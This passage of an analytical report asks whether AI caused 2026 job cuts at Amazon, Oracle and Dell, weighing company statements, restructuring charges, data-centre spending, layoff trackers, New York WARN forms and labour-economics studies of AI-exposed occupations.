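When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate cuts four months later, the main reason it gave was different: to simplify the organisation. In her message of October 28, Beth Galetti described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet, but used it to explain why Amazon had to move faster. Amazon needed "fewer layers and more ownership, to move as quickly as possible", as quoted by The Stack.

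On a call with analysts on October 30, Jassy attributed the cuts to culture and said they were not really about money, or even about AI for the time being. He said Amazon had grown so quickly that it had too many people and layers of management, which slowed decisions and weakened employees' sense of responsibility for their own work.

Jassy's forecast in the memo is compatible with his denial on the October analyst call, because the forecast was about the next few years and the denial was about the present. Writers can quote him both for and against blaming AI, but the October remark is better evidence about the 14,000 cuts because he was talking about those cuts.

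In her January message, Galetti again gave fewer layers, more ownership and less bureaucracy as the reasons for the next 16,000 cuts. By Amazon's account, AI did not directly cause the cuts that make up more than 90% of its entry in the September ranking. The rest may include jobs at Florida warehouses, which Amazon cut because it was converting the buildings.

The Washington state notice gives reason to doubt the culture explanation. Software developers were the largest group in it, and most developers are not managers, but they are the group whose work AI coding tools affect most directly. However, Amazon employs so many developers in Washington that they could be the largest group in almost any broad cut there. Comparing developers' share of the layoffs with their share of the corporate workforce would be more informative, but Amazon has published neither figure.

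### Dell: three years of the same explanation

Dell attributes its falling headcount to reorganisations and limits on outside hiring, and does not list AI as a reason. Its wider effort to modernise the business could include AI tools, but its explanation for the decline has hardly changed in three years. Oracle, by contrast, rewrote its explanation in 2026 to include AI.

When Dell's executives have mentioned AI in connection with job cuts, they have mostly described it as a product to sell. In August 2024, sales executives Bill Scannell and John Byrne told staff in a memo that Dell was getting leaner, cutting layers of management and changing where it invested. The reorganisation included a new group to sell AI products. Moving money and people towards AI servers can eliminate jobs elsewhere in the company, but this results from a change in what Dell sells rather than from software doing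 the work.

Dell has not said that AI replaced staff. That is weak evidence that AI played no part, since the company doesn't have to give a reason for each job it cuts. But Dell sells the equipment that AI runs on, so if AI had clearly allowed it to operate with 11,000 fewer people, it would have had a commercial motive to tell customers.

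## What the accounts show about cost and motive

AI can lead to job cuts by taking over tasks, but also because a company cuts staff to help pay for data centres, which The Next Web (2026) called "converting payroll into data centre spending". Accounts can't prove what managers intended, but they show the sums involved, and at Oracle those sums rule out the simplest version of this funding explanation.

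### Oracle's restructuring budget

Oracle raised the budget of its 2026 restructuring plan from $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion in March. On September 11, three days before the next layoffs, it added about $700 million, bringing the total to roughly $2.8 billion. Free Press Journal's *Oracle To Spend $700 Million To Expand Job Cuts* linked the September increase to the strain of data-centre investment on cash flow.

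Oracle recorded $1.84 billion in restructuring and other expenses in fiscal 2026, nearly all of it for the 2026 plan.

| Part of Oracle | Charged in fiscal 2026 | Share | Expected total, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | $659 million | 37% | $786 million |
| Services | $307 million | 17% | $399 million |
| Hardware | $78 million | 4% | $83 million |
| Other | $760 million | 42% | $835 million |
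| **Total** | **$1,804 million** | | **$2,103 million** |

Oracle doesn't assign research and development or administrative costs to its three businesses, so "other" is probably mostly severance for developers and office staff. AI coding tools, which Oracle said in March allowed smaller product teams, can therefore explain at most about 42% of the cost.

Oracle had charged about $826 million to the plan by the end of November 2025, according to Fortune (2026). CRN reported another $156 million for December to February, which leaves about $822 million for March to May, when Oracle carried out its largest known round of layoffs.

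The autumn charge would come to $275,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 job cuts that Eurofound recorded for that period. That is hard to reconcile with SmarterArticles, which puts Oracle's median pay at $94,740 a year and its maximum US severance at 26 weeks' salary. Oracle probably either laid off many more than 3,000 people in the first half of the fiscal year or recorded the cost of some later layoffs in advance. If it laid off more people, more of the 21,000 belong to 2025.

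The charge also helps estimate how many of the 21,000 were layoffs. The $1.8 billion works out to about $86,000 each for 21,000 people, but $180,000 each for 10,000, which under the US cap would require average salaries of more than $360,000. Severance is more generous in some other countries, and the charge probably covers some people who left after May, but 10,000 layoffs now looks much too low.

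At $86,000 per layoff, the extra $700 million would pay for about 8,000 more layoffs. That is more than the 3,000 to 6,600 estimated for September from US notices, so Oracle may have budgeted for further cuts.

### What the data centres cost

| Oracle, in billions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 67.4 |
| Cash from operations | 20.8 | 32.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 21.2 | 55.7 |
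| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 |
| Interest expense | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Borrowings at year-end | 92.9 | 130.1 |

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure. Oracle's operations generated over 50% more cash in fiscal 2026 than the year before, but its capital expenditure rose by more than 160%.

Oracle made up the difference mainly by borrowing. It raised $42.7 billion from bonds, $5.0 billion from preferred shares and $4.9 billion from selling investments, mostly its stake in the chip designer Ampere. After paying $5.8 billion in dividends, it ended the year with $31.9 billion in cash and securities, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Oracle had also signed $260 billion of leases, almost all for data centres, that had not yet begun and did not appear on its balance sheet.

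Oracle planned to spend even more in fiscal 2027. The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026) reported expected capital expenditure of up to $95 billion, of which customers would repay as much as $25 billion. Oracle (2026) forecast revenue of $90 billion and expected to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. The remaining $30 billion would use up most of Oracle's operating cash flow and push its balance sheet "to its limit", according to Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?*

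Oracle's first quarter went better than analysts had feared. Oracle (2026) reported record operating cash flow of $23 billion and free cash flow of minus $5 billion, and it sold $20 billion of new shares. Capital expenditure that quarter was $28.5 billion, more than in all of fiscal 2025.

### How much 21,000 jobs save

The saving depends on the average cost of a job, which Oracle doesn't publish. Median pay of $94,740 is a reasonable low assumption, though it may leave out costs such as equipment and office space. Oracle's research and development spending is about $221,000 per employee in that function, including computers. Developers are among Oracle's more expensive employees, so $200,000 is a generous high assumption for the company-wide average.

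| Assumed annual cost per job | Annual saving on 21,000 jobs | Share of fiscal 2026 capital expenditure | Share of the $70 billion Oracle expects to pay itself in fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $94,740 | $2.0 billion | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| $200,000 | $4.2 billion | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| $400,000 | $8.4 billion | 15% | 12% |

The last row is close to TD Cowen's estimate. In February, Capacity (2026) reported that the investment bank thought cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs could free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow, or roughly $333,000 to $400,000 per job. That is far more than Oracle spends per person even in research and development. TD Cowen may have included savings beyond pay, or assumed that Oracle would cut its most expensive staff. Even $10 billion would have covered only 18% of capital expenditure in fiscal 2026.

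Oracle's reported expenses fit the lowest assumption best. SmarterArticles found that combined expenses for sales and marketing, research and development, and administration were $342 million lower in the quarter to August 2026 than in the same quarter a year earlier, a saving of about $1.4 billion a year. These three functions lost about 14,000 of the 21,000 jobs, so the annual saving is roughly $98,000 per job. Pay rises and new hires reduce that figure, so the lost jobs may have cost more than $98,000 each.

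Oracle saved even less in fiscal 2026, because it paid $1.3 billion in severance that year. If people left at an even rate through the year, Oracle saved an average of about half a year's pay per person, or $1.0 billion in total at the median. On that assumption, the cuts cost more cash than they saved by the end of May.

Payroll savings therefore paid for at most a small part of Oracle's data centres. Lenders and customers each paid for far more. By June, customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under large AI contracts. Oracle also spent more on its dividend than 21,000 jobs would cost at $200,000 each. If management had simply needed a few billion dollars, it could have cut the dividend instead of laying anyone off, though that would have upset shareholders.

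### Why a small saving could still matter

Comparing one year's wages with one year's construction spending understates the value of the cuts, because Oracle saves the wages every year but buys each building or chip only once. The yearly saving can pay the interest on a much larger debt. In February 2026 Oracle sold ten-year bonds at 5.7% interest. At that rate, $2.0 billion a year covers the interest on $35 billion of debt, and $4.2 billion a year covers it on $74 billion.

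Those amounts are too high, because Oracle must also repay the principal and eventually replace the chips. If it repaid a loan in equal instalments over five years, the same savings would support borrowing of only about $8 billion or $18 billion. Either would help, but is well short of one year's capital expenditure.

The cuts have a larger effect on profit. A saving of $2.0 billion equals 10% of Oracle's $20.6 billion operating income in fiscal 2026, and $4.2 billion equals 20%. Oracle also had a reason to look for savings outside its data centres, because the profit margin of its cloud and software business fell from 63% to 59% as infrastructure costs rose. Zacks, an investment research site, reported that Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, expected gross margin to fall again in fiscal 2027 as new data centres opened.

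The margin in the services business, which includes consulting, rose from 19% to 27% as revenue grew 10% and costs fell slightly. Headcount fell about 8%. AI tools may have made the remaining consultants more productive, or some of the work may have gone to contractors instead. After adjusting for exchange rates, spending on outside contractors rose by $37 million while employee costs fell by $54 million.

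Layoffs also raise the profit figure that Oracle highlights for investors before they save the company cash. That figure, adjusted operating income, excludes restructuring charges, so it reflects the lower salaries but not the severance. For March to May 2026, Oracle attributed record adjusted operating income to revenue growth and "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter".

Lenders and shareholders were pressing Oracle throughout this period. Ford and King (2025) reported in *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending* that Oracle's shares fell 11% on December 11, 2025, after the company raised its capital expenditure forecast by $15 billion. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached its highest level since 2009. Doug Kehring, then the principal financial officer, told analysts that Oracle was committed to keeping its investment-grade credit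 rating, which marks a borrower as relatively safe.

Early in 2026, TD Cowen wrote that some US banks had pulled back from lending to Oracle-linked data-centre projects, according to Asianet Newsable. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that investors wanted spending to produce higher returns, wider margins and more revenue. In July, S&P Global Ratings lowered Oracle's rating to BBB−, one step above speculative grade.

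Some analysts welcomed cost control. After the September results, Raimo Lenschow of Barclays wrote that Oracle had spent more than expected on data centres but controlled its other expenses, according to 金融界's *一边加码AI投入一边努力控费！甲骨文(ORCL.US)2026财年重组成本再增7亿美元* (2026).

The timing only partly supports financial pressure as the motive. Oracle had recorded nearly half of the fiscal 2026 charge by the end of November, so the December sell-off did not prompt the plan. But the shares had already fallen by about a third since September 10, and management knew how much it had promised to build. The increases in March and September both followed public doubts about Oracle's finances, but AI coding tools were also improving during those months.

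In March, Bloomberg (2026) reported a hiring freeze in Oracle's cloud unit alongside the planned layoffs. The freeze is easier to explain by a shortage of money than by AI taking over tasks. Cloud infrastructure revenue grew by 77% that fiscal year, and a company with ample cash would normally keep hiring in a unit growing so fast.

The accounts also support the possibility that Oracle cut jobs because its business was changing. Revenue from software licences fell 9% in fiscal 2026. In its 10-K, Oracle attributes most of the restructuring initiatives to its emphasis on the cloud and says investments, including in cloud infrastructure, offset some of the savings. It was moving money from one part of the business to another, but the filing gives no amount.

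Oracle probably cut staff partly to protect its margins and credit rating while it borrowed for data centres, even though the savings were small compared with the cost of building them. This motive doesn't rule out AI also taking over some of the work.

### Amazon and Dell

Amazon (2025) recorded $1.8 billion in estimated severance costs for the quarter to September 2025, just before it announced 14,000 corporate job cuts. That is about $129,000 per job, or $60,000 if the charge also covered the 16,000 cuts announced in January 2026.

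The simple funding explanation is even weaker for Amazon than for Oracle. At an assumed $200,000 per job, all 30,000 cuts would save $6 billion a year. Amazon initially planned about $200 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 (Amazon, 2026) and had raised the figure to about $220 billion by August, according to *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026). The saving would cover 2.7% of the new total and less than a third of the increase.

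Amazon also had much more profit to draw on. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $27.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up 43% from a year earlier. But its free cash flow fell from $47.7 billion to $14.8 billion before the cuts began, mainly because of capital expenditure, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Reports Strong Q3 Amid AI and Cloud Expansion*. A saving of $6 billion is substantial compared with $14.8 billion, so Amazon's management could have had the same interest in margins and cash flow as Oracle's. Andy Jassy said the October cuts were not really about money, which is some evidence against that motive, and no document like Bloomberg's report on Oracle contradicts him.

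As a supplier, Dell has no comparable construction costs. Its severance payments for fiscal 2026 were $569 million, less than 3% of the $22.0 billion in AI server revenue it reported for a single quarter later in 2026. Employing 11,000 fewer people would save $1.1 billion a year, assuming each job costs $100,000 a year.

Margins are a more plausible motive at Dell. It buys the main chips in its AI servers from other companies, so much of what customers pay probably goes to suppliers, and lower selling and administrative expenses let Dell keep more of the rest. Those expenses fell by about a fifth per dollar of sales in fiscal 2026. But Dell's headcount began falling in 2023, so the growth in AI server sales in fiscal 2026 can't explain why the decline started.

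## What outside research says about AI as a cause

### Counts that label job cuts as AI-related

By the summer of 2026, Trading Platforms had recorded 160,377 technology job cuts that year and linked 90,065 of them (56%) to AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026). Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026) described the firm's broad AI category as "restructuring, automation and organisational changes linked to artificial intelligence". The category includes both replacing support staff with a chatbot and laying off salespeople to pay for chips.

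The analysts also seem to have counted all of a company's cuts as AI-related. Their AI total includes all 25,754 cuts they list for Oracle, although Oracle's annual report lists AI as only one of several causes of job reductions and doesn't give the number due to AI.

The firm's entry for Amazon looks like a plain mistake. Around the start of July, the firm listed 16,600 cuts at Amazon, according to Compare the Cloud's *Tech Sector Hits 154,000 Layoffs in H1 2026* (2026). Its later AI-linked figure, 17,094, is 494 higher, and Amazon's July 15 notice for the Port St. Lucie warehouse covered exactly 494 employees. The analysts almost certainly counted those employees as AI-related layoffs, although they were losing their jobs because of a building conversion.

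The overall share depends heavily on how the firm classified these two companies:

| Cuts classed as AI-related | Jobs | Share of 160,377 |
|---|---|---|
| as published | 90,065 | 56% |
| without Oracle | 64,311 | 40% |
| without Oracle and Amazon | 47,217 | 29% |

Leaving Oracle out altogether would understate the number of jobs lost to AI, since the company says AI caused some of its cuts. But nobody outside Oracle knows how many of those cuts to count.

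The firm's later figures are inconsistent. By mid-August it had linked 91,275 cuts to AI, and IT Edge News (2026) listed Oracle, Cognizant and Meta as the largest contributors, although Amazon should have been second. If the analysts had reclassified Amazon's cuts, the AI total should have fallen by about 17,000, but it rose by 1,210. Another of the firm's releases gave more AI-related layoffs for the United States (65,357) than for the whole world (39,088), so The Story Thailand left a figure out of its report on that release.

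Stanislava Savisheva, an analyst at Trading Platforms, told Compare the Cloud that many of the year's layoffs were business decisions rather than a direct result of AI replacing workers. The 56% is therefore roughly the share of cuts at companies that were also reorganising around AI, and it is not independent evidence of why any one of them cut jobs.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the reasons employers give when they announce cuts, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) explained. It does not judge causes itself. By its count, US employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January through November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The figure for the same months of 2025 was 54,694, Blumenfeld reported.

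The monthly number of job cuts attributed to AI swings too much to reflect changes in what AI can do. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, according to CME Group (2026), but for only about 8,700 in August, September and October combined. In November the number was 20,992. The count rises and falls with a few large announcements, some of them for cuts planned years ahead.

November's increase also came mostly from outside the technology industry. Blumenfeld reported that technology employers announced 6,949 cuts that month for all reasons. Other industries must therefore account for at least 14,000 of the cuts attributed to AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the new group citing AI was consumer products makers and insurers, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

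A count of the reasons companies give for job cuts is only as informative as their statements. Oracle credited AI when it addressed investors in March but not in its emails to the people it dismissed, so its cuts could be counted under AI or restructuring, depending on which statement the compiler uses. The AI category can also include companies that cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger said of the April figures that AI was replacing the money for the roles, whether or not it was replacing the jobs (CME Group, 2026).

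### New York's question about automation

Since March 2025, New York State's WARN form has included a checkbox asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and employers that tick it must name the technology, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the change in January 2025.

In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among them. Kristin Devoe, a spokesperson for the governor, said Amazon gave its reason as "economic" and mentioned its pandemic hiring. Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel said AI was not the reason for "the vast majority" of its cuts, which doesn't rule it out as the reason for some of them.

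Nationally, employers attributed almost 5% of the job cuts announced in the first 11 months of 2025 to AI. If 5% of the companies filing in New York had done the same, about eight would have ticked the box, rather than none. The comparison is rough because the 5% is a share of jobs, not companies, and a few large employers can account for most of it.

Employers could have left the boxes blank without lying. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres, or because it expects AI to do the work next year, can reasonably answer that automation did not contribute. The form also misses small cuts. Apart from plant closings and a few other cases, an employer has to file only if it lays off 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of the site's staff, according to Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*. The state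 would probably not learn of a layoff in which AI took over the work of a team of 15.

Some employers may prefer not to tell a state government that software replaced their staff. The Department of Labor follows up with every employer to check its filing, but it cannot easily verify an employer's stated motive. The fine for breaking the filing rules is $500 a day.

The New York form is still unusually useful because it ties an answer to one employer and one layoff. Amazon's answer agrees with what the company told its staff and investors. The result HR Grapevine reported in February predates Oracle's New York layoffs of March 31, so it is not evidence about Oracle.

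### Workers in jobs exposed to AI

Labour economists mostly compare occupations rather than rely on what employers say. They rank occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a system such as ChatGPT or Claude could do or speed up, and check whether the more exposed occupations have done worse.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and measured employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

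From 2022 to 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. That left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

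The gap in young workers' employment growth between more and less AI-exposed occupations remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, but it shrinks when they account for education. Growth differed by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but by 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced the difference to 8 points, an estimate uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero. Education may be the real cause, or it may be part of how AI affects employment, since models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The researchers present their results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

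Other researchers doubt that AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called that diagnosis flawed when the gap was 16%, and the main objection in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) is the one stated in its title. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends had diverged earlier, especially in the pandemic, but reply that exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, and that the gap has kept widening since, long after interest rates peaked.

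The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that separation rates, which cover everyone who leaves a job, fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed. At Dell, which has limited outside hiring for three years, an effect of this kind would consist of unfilled posts, which layoff counts do not include. It does not fit Oracle well, because Oracle spent $1.3 billion on severance in one year and dismissed people with decades of service.

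Unemployment claims measure layoffs more directly. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched each claim to the AI exposure of the person's last occupation. They found no statewide surge in claims after ChatGPT's release. People from highly exposed occupations filed 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8% in 2017–19, but the researchers do not count this change as evidence of AI-related job loss. In the San Francisco Bay Area, however, claims from highly exposed workers rose sharply and stayed high through May 2026. They were also elevated in technology industries and among graduates.

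Oracle and Amazon both cut jobs in the Bay Area or in those industries, so these figures probably include some of their former employees. The figures don't show whether AI caused those layoffs, because software development counts as a highly exposed occupation whatever the reason for the layoff. A developer Oracle dismissed to save cash looks the same in the data as one replaced by a coding tool. Hyman and colleagues say the pattern could also reflect technology companies reversing their pandemic hiring, though they find it hard to see how that would explain increases lasting into 2025 and 2026.

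*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared headcount at companies with different levels of AI adoption from 2016 to 2025 and found no large-scale contraction yet. Among technology companies, the heaviest adopters tended to be the larger firms. The data end before Oracle's March layoffs and most of Amazon's January departures. An average over hundreds of companies could also easily hide a 13% fall in headcount at one of them.

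### Cuts made in expectation of AI

Surveys of executives suggest that many companies cut jobs before AI can do the work. For *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide. In anticipation of AI, 39% had made low to moderate headcount cuts and 21% had made large ones, according to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*. Another 29% were hiring fewer people.

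Other surveys give very different proportions. Intelligibberish's *CFOs Plan 9x More AI Layoffs Than Last Year* (2026) reported that in a Duke University survey of 750 chief financial officers, 44% of companies planned AI-related job cuts in 2026, equivalent to about 502,000 jobs. A survey of chief executives of large US companies by the consultancy KPMG in the same season found that only 9% planned cuts because of AI and 55% expected it to increase hiring, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference, since an executive can cut a few posts "in anticipation of AI" and still deny planning to reduce the workforce because of it. The Duke projection also looks high next to the 142,393 cuts Challenger had recorded by the end of November, although companies never announce many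 of their smaller cuts.

No answer in these surveys can be traced to Oracle, Amazon or Dell. But the surveys make Bloomberg's March report on Oracle more believable because, according to the executives' answers, companies commonly cut roles that they expect to need less as a result of AI.

### AI as a pretext

"AI washing" is the charge that companies blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons, such as weak results or too much hiring in the pandemic. The best-known person to make this charge is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026), citing a newsletter, reports that Altman has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman sells AI and has an interest in it not being blamed for unemployment, but he is also in a position to hear how other executives talk.

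Companies have an obvious motive to attribute job cuts to AI, which sounds efficient, rather than to overhiring, which sounds careless. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* adds that share prices often rise when companies present cuts as part of an AI strategy.

There is some evidence that AI had not yet taken over the work of laid-off employees. Fortune (2026) reported in March that John Graham, who directs the Duke survey, described the productivity gains executives were seeing as more a wish than a fact. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue and found that 80% had reduced their workforce and that the cuts were not linked to higher returns, according to Angelo (2026). A data research lead at Trading Platforms told HR Dive (2026) that most companies still lacked AI systems that could fully replace workers and called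 the layoffs "pre-emptive cost cutting measures".

The charge of using AI as a pretext fits Oracle better than Amazon or Dell. Oracle credited AI in front of investors while it was borrowing heavily. Amazon has mostly denied that AI was the reason for its cuts, and Dell has not listed AI as a reason, so neither can be using it as a pretext for the cuts in the September ranking.

One counterargument is that AI tools can reduce the number of people a team needs without doing anyone's whole job, and coding is the strongest case. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite software engineering benchmarks on which AI's score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, well before Oracle's cuts. A benchmark task is much narrower than a developer's job, but the tools were improving fast, so surveys from early 2026 are a poor guide to what the tools could do by September.

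Payroll data offer some support for the reply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists the worker. Young workers' employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. The wording of executives' announcements can't cause that pattern, though a belief that AI will soon do the work could.

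Both explanations can be true of the same layoff. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts* (2026) quotes the argument that technology companies are competing to use AI to do more with fewer people, which frees money for chips. On that view, Oracle's coding tools made it easier to cut developers, and its data-centre bills gave it a reason to spend less on staff.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment can rise or fall when workers become more productive, depending partly on how much demand for the product grows. Oracle's research and development staff shrank by about 7,000 while the company's revenue grew by 17%. To tell how much of that reduction came from AI tools and how much from the shortage of cash, an outsider would need to know how much software each team produced before and after the cuts, and whether contractors or new hires later took over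 the work.
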